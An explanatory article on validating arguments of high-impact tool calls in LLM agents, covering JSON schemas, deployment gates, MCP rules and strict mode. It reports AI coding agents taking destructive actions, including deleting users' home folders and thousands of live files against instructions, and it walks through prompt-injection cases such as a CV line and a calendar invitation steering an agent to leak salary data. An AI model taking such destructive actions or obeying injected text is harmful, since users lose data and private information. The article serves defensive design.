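# Validating the arguments of high-impact tool calls in LLM agents: schemas, deployment rules and how to layer them

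## What a tool call is and where its arguments can be checked

A large language model (LLM) produces only text. An LLM agent is a program that uses such a model to take actions, such as editing files, running commands on a computer, sending mail or turning down the heating. The model asks for an action by producing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies values for it. Each tool has named inputs, called parameters, and the value the model gives a parameter in a particular call is an argument. Another program then carries out the request or rejects it.

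Argument validation checks the values in a tool call after the model has chosen a tool and before anything runs. It matters most for high-impact parameters, where a wrong value can cause serious or hard-to-undo harm, such as the path of a file to overwrite, a shell command, a piece of code, or the state of a door lock. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions and not just look things up.

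### One call from request to effect

Suppose a user tells a home assistant to set the bedroom to 18 degrees. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides what happens next into five steps.

The agent program first sends the model the user's sentence and definitions of the available tools. Each definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the names, types, permitted values and bounds of the arguments the tool accepts. The model reads all this as text. OpenAI's service inserts the definitions into the system message, the standing instructions that come with a prompt, where they take up space.

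In the second step the model returns an answer, or one or more calls. A call looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_81",
  "name": "set_temperature",
  "arguments": "{\"room\": \"bedroom\", \"celsius\": 18}"
}
```

| Part | What it is |
|---|---|
| `type` | Marks this piece of output as a tool call and not as prose for the user |
| `call_id` | A label that later ties the result to this call |
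| `name` | The model's choice of tool |
| `arguments` | The values for the tool's parameters, packed into one string of JSON |
| `room`, `celsius` | The parameters |
| `bedroom`, `18` | The arguments |

Third, the agent program parses the string, finds the function with that name and runs it on those values. Fourth, it sends the output back to the model under the same `call_id`. Fifth, the model replies to the user or requests another call. On a long task this loop repeats many times, and each result becomes part of the text the model reads before it fills in the next arguments.

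Until step three, the call is only text in an ordinary program, and nothing happens in the bedroom. A developer can add a gate before that step, which is code outside the model that allows, refuses or holds each tool call before it runs.

Tools often run in a separate program, which another company may have written. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting to such programs. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a client communicates with the model and a server provides the tools. The client requests the server's tool definitions, the model picks a tool, the client forwards the name and arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. Both the client and the server can therefore inspect the arguments before they take effect.

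Every tool call involves two decisions, which tool to call and which arguments to pass. OpenAI lets developers restrict the first by forcing the model to call one named function or limiting it to a short list, but the model still chooses the arguments. How much freedom that leaves the model depends on the tool. A `room` parameter might accept only four names, while OpenAI's "custom tools" accept any string. The guide's example is a tool that executes whatever Python code the model writes, so someone who knows only that the model chose that tool can predict almost nothing about what the call will do.

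### How arguments fail

Some arguments do not fit the schema. The model may send the word "cool" where a number belongs, leave out the room, or make up a parameter that the tool does not have. A program can catch all of these errors by comparing the call with the schema. Strict mode, a provider's setting, prevents them by restricting generation so that arguments fit the schema.

Other arguments fit the schema but still cannot take effect. For example, "bedroom" may be a permitted value while the bedroom thermostat is offline. A sample error message in the Model Context Protocol specification rejects a departure date because it must be in the future. The server returns such a failure as a normal tool result with an error flag and an explanation, and the client should pass it to the model so that the model can retry with better values. Dates in the wrong format and numbers out of range are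 handled the same way. The first revision, Model Context Protocol (2024), listed invalid arguments as protocol errors, along with unknown tools. The 2026 text keeps protocol errors for faults a model is less likely to repair. Because a rejected argument now comes back to the model as feedback, whoever writes a gate should expect a second attempt.

Some arguments match the schema and execute, but are still wrong. For example, the user says "bedroom" and the model sends "nursery", or the user asks for 18 degrees and the model sends 28. The thermostat changes, the tool reports success, and the model continues as if the call had been correct. Most of the difficulty comes from errors like these, because they produce no error message. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email call in which every field is valid but the body contains customer data from a different task. A schema can rule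 out some of these errors, for instance by capping the temperature at 22, but it can't check whether an allowed value is the one the user wanted.

### When someone else picks the argument

A wrong argument may be the model's mistake, or somebody may have intended it. In prompt injection, someone places text in material the model reads and gets the model to follow their instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model treats the line as an instruction.

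Databases have a similar problem, in which an attacker types a command into a field meant for data. Parameterised queries solve it by keeping commands and data separate, so the database engine never runs the contents of the field. David C warns against expecting an equivalent fix for language models, because a model has no separate channel for data and only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from everything before it. Training and marking can lower the odds that a model follows a stray instruction. Filters for known bad phrases are weaker, because an attacker can always rephrase. He concludes that designers should assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and should put more of their effort into deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do regardless of the text the model receives.

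He calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what Hardy called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Anyone who ran the company's compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The billing file was in the same directory. When a user named that file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. The user was allowed to run the compiler, and the argument was a valid file name.

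A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone not entitled to it. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use when it opened a file.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users can pass on only the capabilities they hold, so nobody without access to the billing file could have supplied it as an argument. Hardy did not think that checking the file name was a sound general fix. The system directory did not yet have a name when the programmers wrote the code. Banning the whole directory would also have blocked people with legitimate reasons to use it, and banning only the billing file would have left the other files there unprotected.

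That is a serious objection to checking arguments at all, and it is no weaker for LLMs. But a model writes its arguments as text, which refers to things by name. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework in the literature they reviewed that enforces the capability approach from end to end. Until one exists, agents have to rely heavily on checks. These checks face a harder case than Hardy's because the hostile request can arrive inside an invoice or a web page that the user asked the agent to read.

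### Checking at the moment of use

Complete mediation requires a system to check every access at the moment of use. Saltzer and Schroeder formulated the rule in 1975, and *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a teaching page on their work, quotes it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

Surapani and colleagues build their survey on this rule, taking the single tool invocation as the unit of authorization. They argue roughly as follows. An agent usually receives its credentials before it starts work, when nobody knows which calls it will make. A permission such as `email.send` covers any recipient and any message, so approval at the outset cannot settle arguments that do not exist yet. Cutting the list of tools leaves each remaining tool as powerful as before. Logging helps an investigator afterwards but does not restore a deleted file. The tool, the arguments, the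 user's request and the earlier steps can be compared only when the agent makes the call. Permission can also become outdated, because a call that was acceptable as the first step of a task may no longer be acceptable as the fiftieth.

They also want the decision to be made outside the model. They grant that training makes models propose fewer unauthorized actions, and they would keep it as a first filter. But training doesn't guarantee compliance, nobody can verify it against every hostile input, and it leaves no record of why a call went through.

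In one worked example from a narrative review of 89 sources, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and a calendar invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The gate allows the assistant to read the calendar. When the model then proposes a call to the personnel system, the gate blocks it because the user did not delegate that access and because the arguments come from untrusted content. It blocks the outgoing email on similar grounds. The approach is attractive because neither refusal depends on anyone recognising the invitation as an attack. However, the example is constructed to illustrate the design and does not measure how often it works.

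They ask that each argument be "typed, bounded, canonicalized, and checked before execution". Typing makes the temperature a number, and a bound keeps it between, say, 5 and 22. Canonicalizing a value means resolving it to the single form on which checks are made. For a file path, that form is the real location after the program has followed every link. Without this step, a gate can approve one file while the tool writes to another. The final check compares the resolved value with what this user and this task permit. In their example, an email tool should distinguish a draft from a sent message, an internal recipient from an external one, and an address someone approved from one the model inferred. They admit that a call can pass the type checks and still violate the purpose of the task.

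### Where a check can sit

Between the model and the effect there are five places for a check, and different people control them.

| Place | Who controls it | What a check there can do | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that serves the model | Make arguments fit the schema as the model generates them | Whether a well-formed value is the right one |
| Agent program | The developer or organization running the agent | Compare the call with the user's request and earlier steps | Calls that reach the tool by another route |
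| Gateway | Usually an organization's platform or security team | Apply the same rules to calls from many agents | The task, and where the values came from |
| Tool | Its developer, or the service behind it | Test arguments against live records and permissions | Everything about the task that the caller did not pass along |
| Operating system | The administrator of the machine | Limit files, network and processes, whatever the arguments | The purpose of an action inside an application |

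The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but only recommends that clients show the inputs to the user and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. An agent developer who connects to someone else's server has to trust its operator to validate the inputs.

The same specification lets a tool's developer mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into a header of the web request, where a gateway can read it without opening the body. In the specification's example, a database tool, the developer marks the region where a query will run but not the query itself. A gateway that reads only headers could therefore check the region but not what the query would do.

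Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off that holds throughout the table. The closer a check is to the model, the more context it has and the less power it has to stop a call. The operating system, for example, can block a destructive delete but cannot determine whether the user wanted an email sent. In their calendar example, a gateway at the mail service receives a valid credential and an outside recipient, and unless the call carries more information, it must refuse all outside mail or let this message through. A wrapper around the mail tool can enforce a rule about recipients but cannot distinguish this message from one the user asked for. Only a gate in the agent program that keeps provenance, the record of where an argument's value came from, can refuse the message on that basis. If another agent calls the mail service directly, however, the call bypasses that gate, and only a check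 at the service can stop it.

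## Why a correct choice of tool does not make a call safe

The simplest gate checks the tool's name against a list of permitted tools and ignores the arguments. Such a list is short and easy to read, but it permits each tool with every argument the tool accepts. If the list includes a deletion tool that takes any path, the agent can delete a temporary file or the user's entire home folder.

In symbols, let L be the list, A(t) the set of arguments that tool t accepts, and h(t, a) the harm from calling t with argument a. The worst the agent can do in one call is then:

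worst harm = max h(t, a), over every t in L and every a in A(t)

Removing a tool reduces the worst harm an agent can do only if no remaining tool can do as much. Suppose an agent has a calendar tool, a thermostat tool and a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Removing the calendar tool would leave the agent about as dangerous as before, but restricting which commands the shell accepts could make it much safer.

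Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured how much checking the arguments adds. They built an environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools, placed hostile instructions in material the agent reads, and compared four increasingly strict gates. A separate program checked whether each executed call did something the user's request did not authorise. The harm score runs from 0 to 10 and depends mostly on the tool. Writing a file scores 3, deleting one scores 7, and changing a machine's settings scores 9.

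| What the gate checks | Attack variants it admits, of 33 | Success of an attacker with 25 attempts | Mean worst harm from that attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name only | 27 | 85% | 5.54 |
| Arguments, with naive checks | 18 | 85% | 5.54 |
| Arguments, with hardened checks | 6 | 31% | 1.69 |
| Permissions tied to the task, plus a rule on confidential data | 1 | 8% | 0.23 |

The naive argument checks stop nine more variants than the list of names does, but against an attacker who keeps trying, they are no better than having no argument check, because the attacker needs only one variant that passes.

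The last two columns come from a simulation in which the model obeys the attacker with an assumed probability. The count of variants doesn't depend on that assumption, but the same team wrote both the attacks and the gates, so I trust the ranking more than the percentages.

Even the strictest gate let some harm through, such as a false statement in a report the agent was allowed to write or a phishing link in an email it was allowed to send. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more argument checking can't eliminate this remaining harm.

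### Limiting the agent to the tools its task needs

A list of allowed tools can also change with each task. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AgentDojo*, which simulates office, Slack, travel and banking applications. They paired 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security test cases, and hid each attacker's instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent would read. Before the agent read any of these, the model was asked which tools the user's task required, and a "tool filter" removed the others. For example, an agent asked to summarise email would still be able to read messages but not send them.

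With the filter, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5% of cases. Without it, the same type of attack succeeded in 57.7% of cases according to one table in the paper and 47.7% according to another. The filter worked well because many of the users' tasks only required reading, while the attackers' goals required state-changing calls, which alter something outside the model.

In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools the task needed were also sufficient for the attack. In the banking tasks, for example, one user asks the agent to pay a bill, and one attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to his own account. Both need the payment tool, and the calls differ only in the recipient and the amount. If every successful attack fell within that 17%, attacks succeeded in about 44% of those cases (7.5 divided by 17), which is not far below the rate without any filter. This figure is calculated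 rather than measured, but it fits the idea that a tool filter gives little protection when the user and the attacker need the same tool.

Debenedetti and colleagues describe other weaknesses of the filter. It fails if the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has seen an earlier result. If the agent handles several tasks in one conversation, a hidden instruction could tell it to wait for a task that makes the right tool available. An attacker may not even need an extra call. For example, a hotel listing could persuade the agent to recommend that hotel.

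These results are from 2024, with one model and an attack that did not adapt to the filter. In the 2026 simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a gate that checked only tool names did much worse, cutting the success rate of a single disguised attack from 63% to 53%. The 2024 and 2026 results aren't directly comparable, but some of the 2026 attacks rewrite the arguments of a call the agent already planned to make. The task needs the tool in such a call, so a check of tool names alone would not block it.

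### What one wrong argument does

Bad arguments also arise without an attacker. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied what happens after a single wrong value enters a task. The agents used simulated weather, calendar and medical tools, and each task ran twice on the same model, once undisturbed and once with an altered tool call. In the altered run, a program changed the first tool call after the model had written it, replacing one important argument with a wrong value that still fitted the schema. For example, it changed London to Manchester, moved a date by 180 days, or swapped one patient's identifier for another's. The agent received the result of the altered call and carried on.

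The two runs in each pair used the same task, model, prompt and settings, so a difference in their results reflects the wrong argument in one of them plus some chance variation. If the wrong arguments had gone to a separate group of tasks, a difference might only have meant that one group was harder.

A program scored the runs without using a language model. It counted a run as correct only if the agent called the right tools, the executed arguments matched the request, any changes to stored data were correct, and the values in the final answer agreed with the correct tool results.

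Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% in the undisturbed runs to 74.5% in the altered runs, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). Only the altered run was wrong in 286 pairs, and only the undisturbed run was wrong in 47.

That average includes 351 pairs in which neither run executed a tool, so both runs counted as wrong and the altered value had no executed call to affect. Gurram also looked at the 376 pairs in which the altered run executed at least one call and none of its calls failed validation. In these pairs, the error rate rose 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agent had solved 277 of these tasks without the alteration, and it failed 186 of those with it. This larger increase is descriptive and not a clean causal estimate, because Gurram selected the pairs by what happened after the argument changed.

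In 157 of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In 135 of those 157 pairs, the final answer also contained values that the correct tool result did not support, so the mistake usually reached the user. This second count matters because the scoring may make the first partly true by definition, since an uncorrected wrong argument counts as an error whatever the final answer contains.

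Five models showed increases of between 24.6 and 36.0 points. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash showed almost none, but this was because they often executed no tool, so a wrong argument could do no damage. Gemini executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and GPT-4o-mini executed none in 95 of its 175.

Schema validation does not catch this kind of change, because Manchester and London are both valid cities. A runtime monitor that watched for errors also fired no more often on the altered runs than on undisturbed ones. Gurram suggests comparing the executed argument with the request, for instance by checking that the city in the call is the one the user named. Reading final answers is a poor substitute, since a panel of three language models that compared the answers with short task descriptions detected an increase of only 2.5 points in the same pairs.

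The size of the effect may not carry over to current agents. The models included GPT-3.5-Turbo and others that their makers have since replaced, and each task ran once per condition. The program running the agents was also unusual. It did not show the models the parameter schemas, and if a model wrote a tool call and a final answer together, the program accepted the answer without running the call. When Gurram showed GPT-4o-mini the schemas, its accuracy on undisturbed tasks rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

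The experiment also forced the errors, so it doesn't measure how often models make them. A newer model might well notice that it had received a forecast for the wrong city and ask again. That would be enough for a read-only call, but if the call had deleted the wrong folder, a second call with the right path would not restore it.

### Accidents without an attacker

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files "in a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのCodexに不具合、ホームディレクトリを削除する恐れ* (2026) lists the conditions given by the person responsible for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had given the agent full access without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a running program can reach. The model tried to point the variable that holds the location of the user's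 home folder to a temporary folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake.

Setting up a temporary folder is ordinary work for a coding agent, and a command line is a suitable tool for it, but the target was wrong. Variables make this kind of error hard to see because a variable can keep its name while pointing to a different location. The same command can then delete scratch files one time and a person's documents another.

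OpenAI called the accidents extremely rare and said they should not happen even with full access. Nobody outside the company can calculate a rate from "a handful" of accidents without knowing how many deletions the model carried out safely. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI's documentation says the model tends to take destructive actions instead of asking the user, and that instructions to be especially persistent make this worse.

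Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a second accident. The developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted a script to delete the temporary files that agents leave behind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would recognise the home folder as a dangerous target, and the script did. The test's cleanup step then reused the variable that held this target and deleted 700 GB, including a week's work. Guillemot later recovered most of the data from other copies.

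The safeguard was correct about the call it checked, but the cleanup deletion did not go through it. A gate on the agent's tool calls might also have missed the deletion if it received only a request to run a test script. This is a practical argument for Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation. It also shows why a sandbox is useful even where a gate inspects arguments.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a third case, which is less well supported because the account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A developer had told a Claude agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to the live files. While clearing the test folder, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files. The path as written was in the test folder, so a check would have passed it unless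 it resolved the links to their canonical paths.

### Whether better models would solve the problem

Wrong arguments are not yet rare in recent benchmarks, which strengthens the case for checks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, lists wrong argument names, types and values among the recurring errors and describes such errors as "far from rare" even on fairly controlled tasks. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), most of the models tested consistently produced wrong values and wrong types.

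A schema check would catch some of these errors. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) found that GPT-5 omitted required parameters an average of 8.7 times per task at one of the benchmark's harder levels. Errors are more worrying when the tool and format are correct but the value is wrong, as with a swapped identity or a mistaken date. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), another test of agents, puts these errors in their own category. An overall accuracy score combines both kinds, so a developer cannot use it to work out how many errors would get past the schema.

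Models will probably keep improving on both. Still, a low error rate per call can leave a high chance of at least one accident. If each destructive call has an independent chance p of hitting the wrong target, the chance of at least one accident in n calls is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each call has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident, a thousand calls have a 63% chance of causing at least one. If a much better model errs once in a million deletions, and 100,000 users each have it make ten deletions a day, an average of one user a day loses something. These numbers are invented, and real errors tend to cluster, but the examples show why a developer has to consider the number of calls and the size of the loss as well as the error rate. A user can correct a thermostat set two degrees too high, but earlier correct deletions don't make up for the loss of a folder that has no backup.

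An average error rate is even less informative under attack, because it describes how a model behaves on a sample of ordinary tasks, while an attacker looks for the unusual input that makes the model fail and can try again after each failure. If a defence stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 25 of them has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. Aljumaily and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to the defence got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of those defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

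More capable models are not reliably safer. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that they tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried. There were exceptions, and companies have since trained models to resist such attacks. But Aljumaily and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 when they tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. With the strictest gate in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes, and the gate let the attack through in 1.3%. For the larger model, the figures were 84% and 7.7%. The gate stopped most of the attacks that the models had accepted, though two small models and a fixed set of attacks are thin evidence about frontier systems.

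Better models would still help prevent errors that are hard for a gate to detect, such as passing "nursery" instead of "bedroom" when the rules permit both rooms. They would also send fewer bad calls to the gate, leaving less work for anyone who reviews the held calls.

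## Choosing the parameters to protect and writing their schemas

An agent with thirty tools can easily have seventy parameters. Most need little more than a type check, such as a search query, where bad wording wastes only a few seconds. But a wrong path in a deletion can destroy a year's work, so a developer needs to list the parameters and the damage each one could do before writing any checks.

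### Taking an inventory

For each parameter, the developer asks what the argument changes, whether anyone can undo the change, how far the effect reaches, and who can influence the value. For four common tools the answers look roughly like this:

| Tool and parameter | What it changes | Can the user undo it? | How far it reaches | Who can influence the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell: `command` | Anything the agent's account can change | Often not | The machine and every service it holds credentials for | The user, and anyone whose text the model reads |
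| File write: `path` | Which file loses its old contents | Only with a backup or version history | One file, but a settings file can affect every later session | The user, and whoever named or wrote the project's files |
| Code execution: `code` | Whatever the program can reach | Easily in a throwaway sandbox, often not outside one | As far as the environment permits | The user, and the authors of any data or examples the model works from |
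| Door lock: `state` | Whether people can get in | The setting, but not a burglary | Everyone and everything in the house | The user, and anyone whose message or calendar entry the model reads |

A parameter is often dangerous in only one direction. For a front door, "locked" is a fairly harmless value, but "unlocked" is not. A payment does more harm as the amount rises, while deleting everything older than a given age does more harm as the age falls. If the inventory records the dangerous direction, the developer knows which end of the range needs a limit.

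The last column also changes whenever the agent gets a new tool. Once the agent can read email, strangers can influence a shell that previously only the user could influence. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on risk labels, gives the example of an email search tool, whose risk depends on what else the agent can do. The post cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a hostile calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. Users often mix tools from several servers in one session, so no single server's developer can fill in that column.

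Identifiers deserve more attention than they usually get. A server may return an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, and expect the model to pass it back in later calls. The guidance in the current Model Context Protocol specification calls such a handle "a name, not a capability", and advises servers that authenticate their callers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use it. By Hardy's distinction, knowing a basket's number should not be enough to let a caller empty it.

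Some parameters are unnecessary. If the agent program already has the logged-in customer's ID, a `customer_id` parameter only gives the model a chance to supply the wrong one. Protocol maintainers are drafting a similar extension for files, in which the server marks an argument as a file and the client fills it in instead of the model. Removing a parameter from the model's control protects it better than any check on its value, but this works only where the program has a trustworthy source for that value.

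### Risk labels from the tool's own developer

A tool's definition may include answers to some of these questions. The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach four hints to a tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. If a hint is missing, the client should assume the worst, so it should treat a tool with no hints as one that makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world.

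Both the current specification and the November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), require clients to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server can label its deletion tool read-only and delete files anyway. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label it had no reason to believe. One reasonable answer is to act only on labels that warn of danger. Asking for confirmation because an unknown server labels its tool destructive does little harm, but skipping confirmation because the server labels the tool harmless means relying on an unverified claim.

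Even accurate labels describe a tool as a whole, so they can't show that `path` is the dangerous parameter in a file tool or that unlocking is riskier than locking. They are only a starting point for an inventory.

The specification is stricter about input, which servers must validate. They must also control access and limit the rate of calls. Each server's developer largely decides what the validation checks, and a check that `path` is a string would provide very little protection. These rules come from the July 2026 version, which should remain current until the next one, planned for 30 March 2027 according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

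### Writing the schema

Developers usually write a tool's schema in JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for describing JSON data. It has several versions, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) makes version 2020-12 the default.

Take a tool called `delete_backups` with three parameters. `bucket` names a storage area, `older_than_days` sets an age limit, and `dry_run` makes the tool list what it would delete without deleting it. Suppose the bucket holds 400 daily backups, aged 1 to 400 days. A real run with an age limit of n days, for n from 0 to 400, then deletes:

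backups deleted = 400 − n

A user who asks the agent to remove backups older than 90 days expects it to delete 310 of the 400 backups, but an age limit of 0 days would delete all of them.

A loose schema that gives only the three names and their types accepts 0, because 0 is a whole number. A tighter one looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "bucket": {
      "type": "string",
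      "minLength": 3,
      "maxLength": 63,
      "pattern": "^[a-z0-9-]+$"
    },
    "older_than_days": {
      "type": "integer",
      "minimum": 30,
      "maximum": 3650
    },
    "dry_run": { "type": "boolean" }
  },
  "required": ["bucket", "older_than_days", "dry_run"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `required` list forces the model to supply all three values. Without it, a call that leaves out the age limit passes validation, and the effect of the missing limit depends on the tool's code.

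Setting `additionalProperties` to false makes the validator reject any argument the schema does not name, which catches dangerous misspellings. If the model writes `dryRun` instead of `dry_run`, a schema that allows extra properties and does not require `dry_run` accepts the call. The tool ignores the unknown name and may carry out a real deletion instead of the intended preview.

The numeric bounds matter most here. The minimum of 30 rules out a limit of 0 or a negative number. The maximum adds little safety, because a higher limit deletes less, but it does rule out absurdly large values.

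Length limits and patterns restrict free text. This pattern allows only lower-case letters, digits and hyphens, which keeps slashes, spaces and line breaks out of the name. When the values are few and known in advance, a closed list (`enum` in JSON Schema) is stricter than a pattern. For example, a lock's `state` should accept only "locked" and "unlocked".

Assuming that another system's bucket also holds 400 daily backups, the two schemas treat four real runs as follows:

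| Arguments | Loose schema | Tight schema | Backups deleted if the call runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right bucket, 90 days | Accepts | Accepts | 310, as the user asked |
| Right bucket, 0 days | Accepts | Refuses | 400 |
| Right bucket, 90 days, `dryRun` set to true | Accepts | Refuses | 310, if the tool treats a missing `dry_run` as false |
| Wrong bucket, 30 days | Accepts | Accepts | 370, all belonging to the other system |

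The wrong bucket passes schema validation because its name is as well formed as the right one's. A closed list of the company's buckets would not help if both were on it. Stopping this call requires a deployment rule that restricts the agent to one bucket.

Even with the minimum, a call can delete every backup. Suppose the nightly backup job broke a month ago and nobody noticed, so the newest backup is 31 days old. A limit of 30 satisfies the schema and deletes them all. The schema can't prevent this because it describes only the call, but the tool can check the bucket and refuse to delete the last few copies, whatever their age.

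A minimum of 30 days also doesn't suit everyone. A team that is short of storage might reasonably keep only two weeks of backups, and the minimum would cause a false block for them. The schema applies wherever the tool is installed, so nearly every installation should be able to accept its bounds, and deployment rules should set any tighter limits.

### Constraints that do less than they appear to

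Some JSON Schema rules surprise people who write schemas only occasionally, and several of them let through values that the author thinks the schema rejects.

A pattern can match just part of a value. Without `^` at the start and `$` at the end, the bucket pattern would accept any string containing a lower-case letter, digit or hyphen. Programming languages also differ on whether `$` allows a final line break, so the developer should test the pattern in the validator that will run it.

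The `format` keyword, which marks a string as a date or an email address, by default only describes the string and doesn't restrict it in JSON Schema 2020-12. Some validators enforce it, some enforce it only if the developer turns this on, and some support only certain formats. A field marked as a date may therefore accept "next Tuesday".

Numeric bounds apply only to numbers. If the backup schema did not require `older_than_days` to be an integer, the string "0" would pass the minimum of 30, and a lenient tool might then convert it to a number. Validators also generally ignore keywords they do not recognise, so misspelling `minimum` removes the limit without any warning.

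The ban on extra properties covers only the object where it appears, so each nested object needs its own. Even a tool that takes no arguments benefits from the ban, because a schema that specifies only the object type accepts any object. The Model Context Protocol recommends the ban for such tools.

Optional fields carry a different risk, because the tool's code determines what happens when an argument is missing. JSON Schema's `default` keyword only documents a value, and most validators do not insert it. For example, `dry_run` could be documented as true by default while the code treats a missing value as false and deletes the files. Making the field required solves this. If a field must stay optional, leaving it out should select the harmless behaviour. Many programming languages treat a missing value as false, so a parameter called `execute` fails more safely than one called `dry_run`.

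Schemas from untrusted sources also need caution. A schema can refer to another schema at a web address, and the Model Context Protocol forbids clients and servers from fetching these automatically. It advises them to reject a schema whose reference they can't resolve, rather than treat the missing part as allowing any value. It also recommends limits on schema depth and validation time, since a complicated enough schema could tie up the validator.

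A developer can find most of these gaps by sending the validator, for each constraint, one value that it should refuse.

### How strict mode restricts generation

A model produces text one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. In strict mode the provider first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. At each step it then removes the tokens that could not continue a valid string and rescales the rest. If V is the set of tokens still permitted and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability is:

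p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over every u in V), for t in V, and 0 otherwise

After the opening of the `state` field, for example, the only tokens left are those that begin "locked" or "unlocked".

Strict mode guarantees the form of an argument but can conceal a wrong value. Suppose a user asks for heating in the garage, but the schema lists only "bedroom" and "nursery". Treating each name as one token, suppose also that the model gives "garage" a probability of 90%, "bedroom" 6% and "nursery" 4%. Strict mode removes "garage", which raises the others to 60% and 40%. The tool may then heat the bedroom and report success, whereas without strict mode the gate would have refused "garage" and exposed the mistake. These numbers are invented and don't measure how often this happens, since a model that has read the list may well decline to make the call. Adding an "other" value, which the tool answers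 with a question to the user, gives the model a valid choice when no listed room fits.

In 2024, Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's Ted Sanders on why the company had not made the method the default. His reasons included that the first request with each schema is slow while the service builds the grammar, that some schemas fall outside the supported part of JSON Schema, and that the model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

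Strict mode also changes how developers write optional fields. According to a third-party guide to OpenAI's rules from June 2026, the schema must forbid extra properties and list every field as required. A field that would otherwise be optional accepts `null`, JSON's value for "nothing". This can also create a dangerous default, since a tool that treats a null `dry_run` as false will delete the backups. The tight schema above avoids this by accepting only true or false for `dry_run`.

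### Why the gate must validate again

Providers enforce only part of JSON Schema, and they differ on which part. dottxt, a company that offers its own structured generation, publishes an undated comparison that includes these rows:

| Constraint | OpenAI | Anthropic | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum length | Yes | No | No |
| Pattern | Yes | Yes | No |
| Format | Partly | Partly | Partly |
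| Minimum and maximum number | Yes | No | Yes |

If dottxt's comparison is right, an agent on Anthropic's service could generate `older_than_days: 0` in strict mode even though the schema sets a minimum of 30. Because dottxt competes with the providers it lists, developers should confirm each entry with a test call.

Sources disagree about the OpenAI column. The documentation of ractogateway, a software library that adapts schemas for OpenAI, lists number bounds, length limits, patterns and formats as keywords that OpenAI ignores or rejects, so the library deletes them before sending the schema. OpenAI's guide says that OpenAI supports "much of JSON Schema" and that some features are unavailable. According to an OpenAI help page, the service rejects unsupported schemas with an error.

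A developer who sends the original schema learns from that error that a constraint is unsupported. If a library removes the constraint first, the request succeeds without an error. The schema in the source code still has a minimum of 30, but nothing enforces it. The gate should therefore validate every call against the original schema rather than the copy sent to the provider.

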